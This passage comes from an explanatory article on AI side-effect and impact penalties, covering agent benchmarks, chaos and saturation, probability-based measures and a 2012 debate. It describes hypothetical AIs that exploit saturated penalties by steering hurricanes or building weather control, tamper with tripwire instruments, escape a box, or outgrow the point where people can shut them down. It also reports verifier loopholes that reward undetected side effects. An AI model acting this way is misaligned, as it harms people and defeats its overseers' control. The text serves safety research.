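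A designer who can identify an extra penalty of this kind can remove it. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, propose comparing the world with and without the AI on a very large number of variables. The AI's own electricity consumption cannot be one of them, because it differs whenever the AI is switched on, even if the AI is harmless. The whole county's consumption can be included, as long as the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

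Now suppose the detour crosses a dusty carpet, where the robot stirs up 4 units of dust, while the short route crosses a bare floor, where it stirs up 1. As before, the detour earns 9 points and the short route 9.5, while moving the box adds 1 unit of distance and breaking the vase adds 2. The detour then scores 9 − 5λ and the short route 9.5 − 4λ, so the short route scores higher at every λ. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 2.4 and stands still if it is higher. Subtracting a constant from both penalties or increasing the reward for delivering the box wouldn't help, because both routes would gain equally.

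Irrelevant variation that the agent cannot predict adds about the same expected penalty to every action, so it tends to act as a constant. Predictable variation is more dangerous because the agent can plan around it and may, for example, learn to avoid carpets instead of vases.

These sums assume that the metric adds up changes. Under Euclidean distance, a background change can weaken the penalty for breaking the vase even if it is the same whatever the robot does. Suppose the room brightens by 5 levels whichever route the robot takes. Breaking the vase then raises the distance from 420 to √(420² + 360²), or about 553. That is an increase of 133, compared with 360 in steady light. If the room brightens by 25 levels, the increase is only 31. A λ that is high enough to protect the vase in steady light could therefore be too low when the room brightens. Penalising the squared distance avoids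 this problem, because breaking the vase adds 129,600 in all three cases.

### Records

Many AI agents now work inside software, where the state consists of records such as orders, messages and calendar entries. To test these agents, researchers often compare the contents of a database after a task with the expected contents. This comparison includes changes not mentioned in the task, so it is the closest thing in current practice to a whole-state distance.

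*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer. The agent scores 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and its replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer returns a water bottle, and the agent may change the database only to register that return. It can look up anything and word its replies freely.

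Comparing final databases exactly only works if each task has a single correct outcome. If a customer's instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose different ones in different runs, and the final databases will differ even though both are acceptable. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they found no such ambiguities, running each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times to check. The benchmark also has 50 airline tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison in UI-TAU Bench, which has 1,000 tasks in its full version. In these tasks, the agent also has to build the interface through which the user enters information.

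Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, compare the state before a task with the state afterwards. They built replicas of four services, Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for them. Their software takes a snapshot of every table before and after each run and sorts the differences into three groups:

- added: records that exist only in the second snapshot
- deleted: records that exist only in the first snapshot
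- modified: records that exist in both but have different contents

Each task comes with a list of expected changes, including how many records of each kind should change. Every difference between the snapshots must either match this list or involve only fields that the test ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference counts as a side effect, and the agent scores zero on the whole task, even if it made every change the user requested.

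Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models without giving them documentation for the services. Overall scores ranged from 38.0 for Llama 4 Scout to 88.1 for DeepSeek v3.2. The scores combine completing the task with leaving everything else alone, so they don't show how often the models caused side effects. Pysklo and colleagues also write that τ-bench checks only the target state, not whether the agent changed unrelated data. This doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' description of τ-bench, in which an unrelated change would make the final database differ from the correct one.

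AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) uses hand-written checks instead of one general comparison. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, and 750 tasks based on 250 scenarios. Programs check the final database for the requested result and for collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for. In one task, the agent must request money from colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The checks cover which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing payment requests.

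Hand-written checks can miss unrequested changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last change in each. The checks rejected 9 of the edited runs. In 33 others, the repeat apparently added no data. In the remaining 6, it created an unrequested duplicate and the checks still accepted the run. Abrich also tested WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a web browser. When its check ran once at the end, it accepted an unrequested change in all 36 valid test runs.

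The same benchmarks were much better at detecting incomplete or incorrect work, rejecting 252 of 261 such runs. The other nine had reached the correct result anyway. Abrich designed the edits after reading the code of the checks, so these numbers don't show how often the checks fail in ordinary use. But agents do make this kind of mistake. Among 249 older AppWorld runs in which an agent created a payment request, 29 repeated the request with the same contents, and 6 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed their checks.

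### What the comparisons leave out

Some records change in every run. A new message gets a new identification number and time stamp, so two correct runs will differ in both. Abrich therefore ignores identification numbers, time stamps, automatically assigned numbers and display names when comparing runs.

People are more likely to notice a missing item on this list than on a list of forbidden effects. If the designer of a test forgets to exclude a time stamp, correct runs fail and someone will probably notice, whereas if a designer forgets to forbid a harmful change, the agent can cause it without anyone noticing. Excluding too much is still dangerous, because a time stamp may be unimportant on a chat message but very important on a contract or a medical record.

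*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how a variable left out of a state comparison can matter later. It uses 71 failed AppWorld runs to examine when a replay counts as faithful to the original. Controlling how the replays executed changed the answer in 26 cases under a strict comparison, but in only four when the comparison covered just the database and the test results. Under the looser comparison, one pair of end states counted as matching even though the hidden state of a random number generator differed. The same command then produced different results in the two copies, although the consequences were harmless.

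Comparing end states also does not show who caused a change. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent can operate the software. In a real office, many people may edit the same database while an agent works. Penalising the difference between two snapshots would hold the agent responsible for everyone else's edits, just as a starting-state baseline holds the household robot responsible for the sunset.

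### From tests to penalties

Researchers run all of these comparisons as evaluations after the agent has finished. They do not subtract a distance, multiplied by λ, from the task reward. The results can still affect training. Abrich describes three training methods that compute rewards from AppWorld's checks, so an agent that fails a check for collateral damage may lose reward. An agent that creates one of the undetected duplicates would receive the same reward as one that did the task correctly.

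The tests also have an advantage over a penalty because somebody has already worked out the correct result of each task. A test can compare the agent's final state with that result or with a list of expected changes. A penalty would normally compare the final state with one in which the agent did nothing, so the requested changes would count as distance too. The tests don't need to measure how bad a side effect is either, and in Agent-Diff one unexpected change gives the same score as a thousand.

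Abrich suggests that comparing the whole final state could replace the separate checks for each task and also serve as a penalty during training. Fields that legitimately vary and tasks with several correct results would cause problems. EffectMatch, another 2026 system that Abrich mentions, prevents side effects directly by comparing lasting changes with an approved outcome and blocking those that don't match.

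Records are much better suited to a distance penalty than pixels are. People usually store a field because they have a use for it, so far less of the state is irrelevant. An untouched record contributes exactly zero to the distance, while a pixel can change because of a passing cloud. In a sandbox, the designer can copy the database to get an exact starting state, and can often run the copy without the agent to get an inaction baseline. When the distance is large, the designer can look up which records caused it.

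With records, the designer still has to choose weights. If distance is the number of records changed, an agent that corrects the format of 500 telephone numbers has a distance of 500, while one that deletes the only copy of a contract has a distance of 1. The designer can give contracts more weight, but must first decide that they matter more than the format of telephone numbers. Records also leave out effects outside the software. An insulting email to a customer adds one message to the database, so it has the same distance as a polite one.

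## What happens to the penalty in a chaotic world?

In the examples so far, irrelevant variation added a fixed amount to the distance, but in many physical systems it grows over time. A robot that stirs up dust also moves the air, which changes the draught through the window, and a few weeks later the weather outside differs from what it would have been. A whole-state distance penalty counts all these changes, so its value depends on how fast small differences grow and how large they get before they stop growing.

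### How small differences grow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats chaos as a property of dynamical systems, which are deterministic models of how observable properties change over time. In a chaotic system, two states that start almost identical soon become very different, even though both follow the same rule.

If two states start a small distance δ apart, their distance after time t is roughly δe^(Λt), where the Lyapunov exponent Λ is the average rate of growth. The distance grows if Λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The formula only works while the distance is small, because two states can't move further apart than the size of the system allows.

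A standard example is the logistic map, in which the state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and each step replaces x with 4x(1 − x). If x = sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles θ and any small difference in θ, so Λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

Suppose an action changes x by 10⁻¹². The difference grows to about 10⁻⁹ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁶ after 20 and 10⁻³ after 30. After 40 steps it is as large as the system, since 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹². If the first change were a thousand times smaller, the difference would take only 10 more steps to reach that size.

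From then on, the two runs are effectively unrelated, and simple calculus gives the average distance between them. Over a long run, every angle is equally likely, so the proportion of time that x spends below a given value is F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x. Two unrelated values lie on opposite sides of that point with probability 2F(1 − F). Adding this up over all points gives the average distance between them, 2∫F(1 − F)dx. Substituting x = sin²(πu/2), which makes F equal to u, turns this into

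π ∫₀¹ u(1 − u) sin(πu) du = π × 4/π³ = 4/π² ≈ 0.405

The distance has saturated, meaning it has reached its typical maximum whichever action the agent takes. A change of 10⁻¹² leads to the same average distance, 0.405, as a change of 10⁻³.

Saturation can happen quickly in physical systems too. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces.

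### What saturation does to choice

Suppose everything in the household robot's world has saturated, so that any movement leads to the same expected distance D from the baseline. The robot still earns 9.5 points for the short route through the vase and 9 for the detour.

| Choice | Score if the null action costs nothing | Score if the null action also costs λD |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9.5 − λD | 9.5 − λD |
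| Detour | 9 − λD | 9 − λD |
| Standing still | 0 | −λD |

In the middle column, the robot breaks the vase if λD is below 9.5 and stands still if it is higher. The detour always scores half a point less than the short route, so no value of λ makes the robot take it.

The null action has zero penalty only if the baseline simulation matches what happens when the robot does nothing, which requires exactly the same starting state and the same random events. If the simulator generates its own random noise, or the robot measures the starting state with tiny errors, standing still also leads to a distance of D. Every choice then has the same penalty, so the robot takes the short route however high λ is. The starting-state baseline causes the same problem without any simulation, because a chaotic world moves away from its starting state by itself.

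A running penalty keeps a little more information than a penalty on the final distance alone, because large disturbances saturate sooner than small ones. Over 100 steps of the logistic map, a change of 10⁻³ is saturated for about 90 steps and adds up to a distance of about 36. A change of 10⁻¹² is saturated for about 60 steps and adds up to about 24. The second change is a billion times smaller, but its running penalty is only a third lower, and the final-distance penalty would not distinguish the two.

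Real rooms are only partly chaotic. A broken vase stays broken whatever the air does, so under a metric that adds up changes it still contributes its 2 units to the expected distance. But the chaotic variables add a large constant to every route, which can leave no useful range for λ. They also add noise. If the room contains 10,000 independent quantities that each behave like the logistic map, their total distance after they saturate averages about 4,050 units and typically varies by about 29 from run to run. A robot that simulated each route once would choose mostly by luck, and it would need well over a thousand simulations of each route to detect the vase's contribution reliably.

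### Permissiveness and weather control

An AI whose penalty has saturated may do much worse things than break a vase. Arbital calls one of the risks "chaotic permissiveness". If anything the AI does will rearrange the atmosphere, it might as well do so in a way that helps with its task. For example, an AI that manages a port could attract more ships if a hurricane closed a rival port. Steering a hurricane there would move a vast amount of air, but switching on a fan would eventually do so too, so the hurricane adds nothing to the penalty.

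Arbital points out that even without chaos, a cruder penalty that counted how many variables an action affects would be at its maximum for every action. Moving any object changes its gravitational pull on everything else, if only slightly.

Saturation can also give an AI a reason to control the weather, so that its later actions disturb the weather less. In Arbital's example, an AI paints cars using tiny machines that also quietly build a weather-control system. This adds nothing to the penalty for the first task, since the weather's contribution has already saturated. In later tasks, the AI's actions no longer change the weather relative to doing nothing, so each penalty is smaller. If the system removes w units of distance from each of n later tasks, it reduces the total penalty by nλw. The AI will build the system whenever this reduction exceeds what it loses by building it, so raising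 λ strengthens the incentive.

This incentive arises only if the AI plans across tasks or has one long task with a penalty at every step. Arbital also describes an extreme version in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state under the null action.

### A penalty that works until the model improves

Arbital warns that saturation may not appear during training. An early AI may have a simple world model in which most of its actions leave most of the world untouched. The distance then varies between plans, and the AI chooses careful ones. If it later learns that all its actions affect the weather, the distance saturates and the penalty stops influencing its choices. By then, the AI may be too intelligent for people to shut down.

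Current AI weather models show how a world model can hide saturation. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), compared six AI models with ICON, a conventional physics-based model. They started each model from several states that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

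Two of them, Pangu and Aurora, showed no rapid early growth, which would mean that better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely. The other models showed faster growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

An agent that calculated its penalty with Pangu or Aurora would greatly underestimate how fast its small actions change the weather. These models do reproduce a slower kind of growth, in which differences double about once a day. At that rate, the growth that ICON produced in 12 hours would take about 17 days. The penalty could seem to work over that period only because the model was wrong. Forecast tests might not reveal the error, because both models forecast ordinary weather well. Selz and Craig think the cause is probably the training data, which contain errors about a thousand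 times larger than the changes they tested.

A penalty also works less well in ICON than in the logistic map. In the map, an agent can always delay saturation by one step by halving the change it makes. In the atmosphere, very small differences grow faster than larger ones, so each further halving delays saturation by less. Selz and Craig estimate that the differences reach a quarter of their saturation level within 12 to 13 days, however small they start.

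### How far can chaos be steered?

Chaos makes the weather easy to change, but it also makes the effects of any change hard to predict. To aim a hurricane at a rival port, an AI would need to know which small action leads to which weather.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for small changes to a simulation's initial state that would redirect real hurricanes. They wanted to find plausible extreme storms for uses such as emergency planning, not to control the weather. Their main example was Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and hit Nova Scotia. They searched for a change that would instead turn Fiona west towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

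Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, a weather model that makes it possible to calculate how each number in the initial state affects the forecast. They ran a 48-hour forecast and calculated which initial changes would lower the air pressure near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore. They then adjusted the initial state slightly in that direction and repeated the process 1,000 times. The procedure also penalised large changes to the initial temperatures.

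In the unaltered forecast, the storm ended near Nova Scotia with a minimum pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa). In the altered forecast, it turned sharply west and reached the target at 919 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. The most important changes were outside the hurricane, especially in a trough in the jet stream that later merged with it. Changing only the hurricane delayed its movement north but did nothing more. The same method produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes, in forecasts of two to four days.

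The changes had to be very specific. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the same result. They don't know how likely such a storm is, but it would require a trough near the limit of what weather balloons have recorded at that time of year.

The model is also coarse, with grid cells about 300 km across, so it can't represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa during this period, far lower than in the unaltered forecast. Finer versions of NeuralGCM produced similar storms, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but Hakim and Agrawal still want to test the result in a detailed conventional model.

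Selz and Craig's results are another reason for caution, because NeuralGCM was one of the models that failed their test. That failure may matter less here, since Hakim and Agrawal made much larger changes, including one of 8 hPa to Fiona's initial pressure. But Selz and Craig suggest that small-scale errors could be unusually important when a tropical storm turns into a mid-latitude one, as happens in the altered forecast.

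In the real world, an AI would also have to make these changes physically. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, argue for research into making such changes to prevent disasters. In the Aurora model, they moved Hurricane Sandy's track by about 322 km by adding heat and moisture at two or three places seven days before landfall. These nudges were substantial, raising local temperatures by roughly 7 to 10°C. Aurora also leaves out the fastest growth of small errors, so a single nudge may look more reliable in the simulation than in practice. Huang and colleagues regard delivering the nudges and monitoring their effects as open problems.

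Heninger has also worked on how chaos limits prediction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the assumption that a superintelligent AI would have practically unlimited power. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses stories in which an AI causes a disaster through a long, planned chain of events that starts with a remark slightly changing someone's tone of voice. According to the page, nobody can predict the weather more than 10 days ahead, and anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their inputs daily.

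AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to make the kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, and must do so in less than the Lyapunov time, 1/Λ, in which differences grow by a factor of about 2.7. If chaos in a brain amplified the random motion of its atoms, for example, the controller would have to act on individual atoms.

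These limits make it unlikely that an AI could cause a chosen hurricane next year with one well-placed fan. They are less reassuring about a weather-control system, which could measure the atmosphere continually and keep adjusting its interventions. An AI trying to exploit chaos would therefore have a reason to build such a system.

An AI can also exploit saturation without steering individual storms. Suppose a town's temperature on a given date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C. Once the weather has saturated, the actual and baseline temperatures differ by 5.64°C on average. If the AI permanently warms the town by 1°C, the average difference rises only to 5.70°C. The penalty goes up by about 1%, even though the change is predictable and people may care about it a great deal. The shift would be easier to see if the penalty compared the probabilities of different temperatures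 instead of one actual temperature with one baseline temperature.

### Where the distance is still informative

The argument from chaos applies to distances between exact states over long periods, and what counts as long depends on the system. A difference of size δ reaches the size of the system, L, after a time of about ln(L/δ)/Λ, where 1/Λ is the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time at less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for convection in the Earth's mantle. So a comparison one hour after an action could still be informative about the weather, but not about the exact activity of a person's brain after a conversation with the robot.

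Hakim and Agrawal successfully used a distance penalty in their search, though it covered only temperatures, not the whole state. They applied it at the start of the forecast, before chaos could amplify the changes, and raising its weight steadily weakened the storm. The pressure fell to 896 hPa with no penalty, 919 hPa with their standard weight, and 940 and 950 hPa with five and ten times that weight.

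A short horizon misses delayed harm, such as a vase falling after being left on the edge of a shelf, but more of the state saturates as the designer simulates further ahead. In a chaotic environment, no horizon may be both long enough to catch the harm and short enough to avoid saturation.

Damped systems don't have this problem, because small differences shrink. If the robot knocks a hanging lamp 10 cm to one side and friction halves the swing every ten seconds, the difference is about 0.1 mm after 100 seconds, while a broken vase is still broken. Waiting a little before measuring the distance would therefore remove some irrelevant variation and leave the lasting damage.

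Databases are also less affected, because a record normally stays the same until someone changes it. An agent that edits one calendar entry in a sandbox doesn't gradually alter all the others. But records can still diverge from the baseline when people or programs react to a change. If an agent books the last seat on a flight, the next customer takes another flight and may displace somebody else. After months of bookings, that one ticket could make much of the airline's database differ from the baseline.

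## Does comparing probability distributions remove the noise?

Once the weather has saturated, the plain distance hardly changes when an AI warms a town by 1°C. A designer can make the penalty register the warming by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. The agent simulates the future many times with its action and many times with the null action, and the penalty depends on how much the two sets of outcomes differ as a whole. Reshuffling the weather leaves every temperature as likely as before, so it adds nothing to the penalty, whereas warming the town increases the penalty because it makes high temperatures more likely.

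### Energy distance and earth mover's distance

A probability distribution gives the probability of every possible outcome. Statisticians have several ways of measuring how far apart two distributions are. One is the energy distance:

2E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′)

X and X′ are the outcomes of two independent simulations with the agent's action, Y and Y′ are the outcomes of two without it, and E is the average over many simulations. The first term uses the distance between outcomes with the action and outcomes without it. The other two terms subtract the distance that chance alone would produce. In the town, the energy distance is exactly zero with no warming, about 0.11 with 1°C of warming, and 0.45 with 2°C. For small shifts, it grows roughly with the square of the shift.

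The earth mover's distance treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Warming the town by 1°C shifts the whole distribution by one degree, so the distance is 1, and warming it by 2°C gives a distance of 2.

Comparing distributions removes the effect of saturation in the logistic map. Two unrelated runs are 0.405 apart on average. If the agent disturbs x slightly and then leaves it alone, the disturbed and undisturbed runs end up with the same distribution, so the energy distance is 2(0.405) − 0.405 − 0.405 = 0. If the agent instead holds x at 1, the average distance between 1 and an undisturbed x is 0.5 and the controlled value never varies, so the energy distance is 2(0.5) − 0 − 0.405 = 0.595.

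| What the agent does to x | Average plain distance | Energy distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs it, then leaves it alone | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds it at 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.231 | 0.318 |
| Holds it at 1 | 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.5 |

Under the plain distance, an agent that has already disturbed x minimises its penalty by freezing x at 0.5, because the middle of the range is closer on average to wherever x would have been. This is the simplest form of the incentive to control the weather. Both distribution distances reverse it, because they penalise freezing x but not leaving it to vary chaotically.

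The repair also helps the household robot. In the earlier room, noise from 10,000 chaotic quantities hid the 2 units from the broken vase, but those quantities add nothing to the energy distance. When outcomes are certain, the energy distance is twice the plain distance, so moving the box adds 2 and breaking the vase adds 4. The short route then scores 9.5 − 6λ and the detour 9 − 2λ, and the robot takes the detour for any λ between 0.125 and 4.5.

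The robot has to estimate these averages from a limited number of simulations. If the 10,000 quantities are independent and the metric adds up changes, an estimate from 100 simulations with the action and 100 without it is typically off by about 0.8. With an error that small, the robot can detect the vase's 4 units, whereas with the plain distance it needed well over a thousand simulations.

The earth mover's distance is much harder to estimate for a whole room. With 100 simulations of each kind, even the best-matched pairs of rooms are about 4,000 units apart, because no two simulations agree on 10,000 chaotic quantities. The estimate is therefore near 4,000 even when the true distance is zero, which brings back the saturation. The robot could calculate the distance for each quantity separately and add the results, but it would then miss changes in how the quantities vary together.

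Such changes can matter. Suppose a hospital has two generators, each out of order on one day in 100, independently of the other, so that both are out on one day in 10,000. If an agent rewires them so that they always fail together, both are out on one day in 100, although each fails as often as before. Comparing the generators one at a time gives a distance of zero. The energy distance over both generators is also zero if d adds up the changes in each variable, because it is then the sum of a separate energy distance for each one. The earth mover's distance over both is about 0.02, and an energy distance based on Euclidean distance is also above zero.

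Neither measure removes irrelevant changes that the agent can predict. If the robot opens a curtain, or its detour always lifts dust from the same carpet, the change appears in every simulation and counts in full. Comparing distributions removes changes that don't alter the probabilities, which are not the same as changes that nobody minds.

### Coarse-graining by billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a comparison of probabilities for the whole world. Their designer picks a very large number of variables and sorts possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell when every variable has the same value in both. Continuous variables need a sensible division into ranges. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

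R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|

The suggested variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables serve as tripwires and need not matter in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein want enough of them, "millions if not billions", that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. Unlike with a list of protected objects, the designer does not have to foresee the harm, only to choose variables so diverse that any large harm would affect some of them.

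The designer doesn't have to measure the variables either, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The variables can even be defined loosely. For example, the stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, but the noise would still put the world in some cell, and the AI can compare that cell's probability with and without the AI's presence.

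*The mathematics of reduced impact* had already listed weaknesses in the idea, which uses variables such as the price of circus tickets and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. An AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping all of these figures steady. More plausibly, it could tamper with the instruments that report them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values. The variables are meant to stop it before it gains control, because any path to control should disturb at least one of them.

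The baseline also needs care, because if the AI fails to turn on, its designers will probably try again. The "off" distribution would then describe a world in which the same AI starts a little later, so comparing it with the "on" distribution would understate the AI's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem but leave its solution to other work.

A more basic difficulty is that the maximum in the formula can be tiny even when the AI changes the world drastically. Suppose the designer uses 100 yes-or-no variables, and without the AI each is an independent coin toss. There are 2¹⁰⁰ cells, each with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If an AI seizes control of ten variables and fixes them all at "yes", the probability of each cell that is still possible rises to about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, so R is also only about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. With billions of variables, R would be far smaller. The designer could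 compensate with an enormous penalty weight, but its size would depend on how unpredictable the world is.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. One option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all cells and ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.999 for the AI that fixes ten variables. But fixing a single variable already gives 0.5, and fixing all 100 gives barely more than fixing ten, so this measure also saturates. It also ignores how different two cells are. Suppose a town's temperature was certain to be 19.9°C, an AI makes it certain to be 20.1°C, and the boundary between two cells is at 20°C. The total variation distance is then 1, while the earth mover's distance is only 0.2 because it takes into account how far apart the outcomes are.

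### Estimate first, subtract second

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the reason for using probabilities with a very close election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. The breakfast has changed who governs, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. The measure should count changes that someone could have predicted beforehand. If Alice had a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast, the difference in probability is zero, whoever wins.

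*The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the AI should estimate the probability of an outcome with the second AI running, then estimate it without the second AI, and only then take the difference. Armstrong uses a hurricane to show why this order matters. He may be sure that switching on an AI will move a hurricane but not know where. If he estimates the difference directly, he knows it is large.

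Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten towns, and the AI's activity picks a new town at random. If we estimate the probabilities first and then subtract, each town has a 10% chance of being hit with or without the AI, so all ten differences are zero. Estimating the difference directly means imagining somebody who knows where the hurricane goes in each case. The AI's activity has a 0.9 probability of moving the hurricane to a different town, and when it does, that person's probability falls from 1 to 0 for one town and rises from 0 to 1 for another. The expected total change is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same as for an AI that moved hurricanes on purpose.

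Another proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein comes close to the order that Armstrong had warned against. They suggest that an AI has low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had ever existed, like an inhabitant of 19th-century London who left no record. The AI would estimate how much its existence changes the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign, given full access to the evidence. Because such a reasoner might always detect an AI, however careful it was, they suggest measuring how much randomly chosen evidence the reasoner needs before the odds reach ten to one. An AI that reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough, while traces scattered by chaos would take far more evidence to find.

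Both texts also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their spread and the number and height of their peaks, without matching up particular worlds. This approach relies on a powerful AI making the future much narrower than it would otherwise be, which may not happen. If a hurricane has a 90% chance of staying at sea and a 10% chance of hitting a city, an AI that swaps the two probabilities leaves the shape unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that this approach gives very little understanding of what is being compared.

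### The 2012 exchange

The comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact* contain the most detailed early argument about whether using probabilities solves the problem of chaos. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote Arbital's page on low impact, expected that under any coarse-grained measure the AI would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto its baseline path.

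Paul Christiano, an AI researcher thanked in Armstrong's post, replied that an AI with a capped goal would never accept so large a penalty, provided that the nanotechnology itself reliably counted as impact. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't deal with the butterfly effect. He argued that even transistors firing in a sealed box have effects that spread and grow, so every action except the null action would carry a huge penalty. The AI would then stay within whatever counted as the null action and pursue its goals through details the definition left open, such as the timing of its display.

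Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons may change the weather, but it hardly changes the probability that the AI assigns to any particular weather. He made the mathematical claim that if a chaotic system has many random inputs, changing one of them leaves the distribution of outcomes almost the same. For example, he wrote that what he did at that moment would not noticeably change the odds of a coin he flipped the next day. He proposed measuring the change in the distribution with the trace distance, a measure from quantum physics that equals the total variation distance for ordinary probabilities.

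Yudkowsky responded with a story in which an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and seeing the answer makes the user sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane. Yudkowsky couldn't see how the trace distance would prevent this outcome.

Christiano asked readers to imagine that a hurricane happens if an odd number of a million small events occur, including the sneeze. The sneeze always changes the outcome, because one more event switches the total between odd and even. But anyone who is unsure about the other events learns almost nothing about the hurricane from the sneeze. If the AI is 90% sure about each of just 100 other events, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. To predict the effect, the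 AI would need near-perfect knowledge of almost everything else. If it knew each of a million other events with 99.9999% certainty, the sneeze would change the probability by about 14 percentage points.

A commenter called wedrifid objected that the hurricane's "background probability" only reflects someone's ignorance, since the sneeze either prevents the hurricane or doesn't. This is true, but it doesn't refute Christiano, because his penalty was supposed to measure beliefs. Christiano added that real chaotic systems depend on huge numbers of random quantum events, which would leave even a very knowledgeable AI uncertain.

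wedrifid's next example was stronger because it involved no chaos. The question to the AI is whether a certain program ever stops, and the answer amounts to the proof of a theorem. The theorem leads to new physics, and the physics to a new way of producing energy. The AI can predict that its answer will transform the world, even if it can't predict the details, and refusing to answer would also have consequences. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough for his argument. His own version would have been an AI whose answer causes a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the AI moves heaven and earth to reunite them.

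Christiano then narrowed the penalty to cover only the world outside the box and only the next hour. After half an hour, the operators would destroy everything in the box except a register containing the answer, which they would read when the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether any of the safety still came from the impact measure, since an AI that cared about nothing beyond the next hour and could output only a few bits would be just as limited without one. Christiano largely accepted this. He described the proposal as a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had argued for so long only to show that butterfly effects weren't the obstacle. He was more doubtful than Armstrong that any such measure would allow an AI to do useful work.

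Christiano's argument about chaos was the stronger one. An AI that cannot predict its effect on the weather has no penalty to cancel, and the figures for the logistic map show that taking control would create one. Yudkowsky's objection still holds for consequences that the AI can foresee, because the AI has the ordinary incentive to offset them and comparing distributions does not remove it. Few researchers pursued the question soon afterwards. Barnett's survey of the first five years of work on impact measures covered only four texts, including Armstrong's post.

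### Whose beliefs?

The penalty now depends on what someone expects, so it also depends on what they don't know. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage. If an AI has difficulty predicting an outcome, the outcome's probabilities with and without the AI will be closer together, which helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

Ignorance reduces the penalty for harm just as effectively. Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong theory of physics and invents a machine that would destroy the world. According to its theory, the machine does nothing in particular, so its two distributions are the same and it receives no penalty for building the machine.

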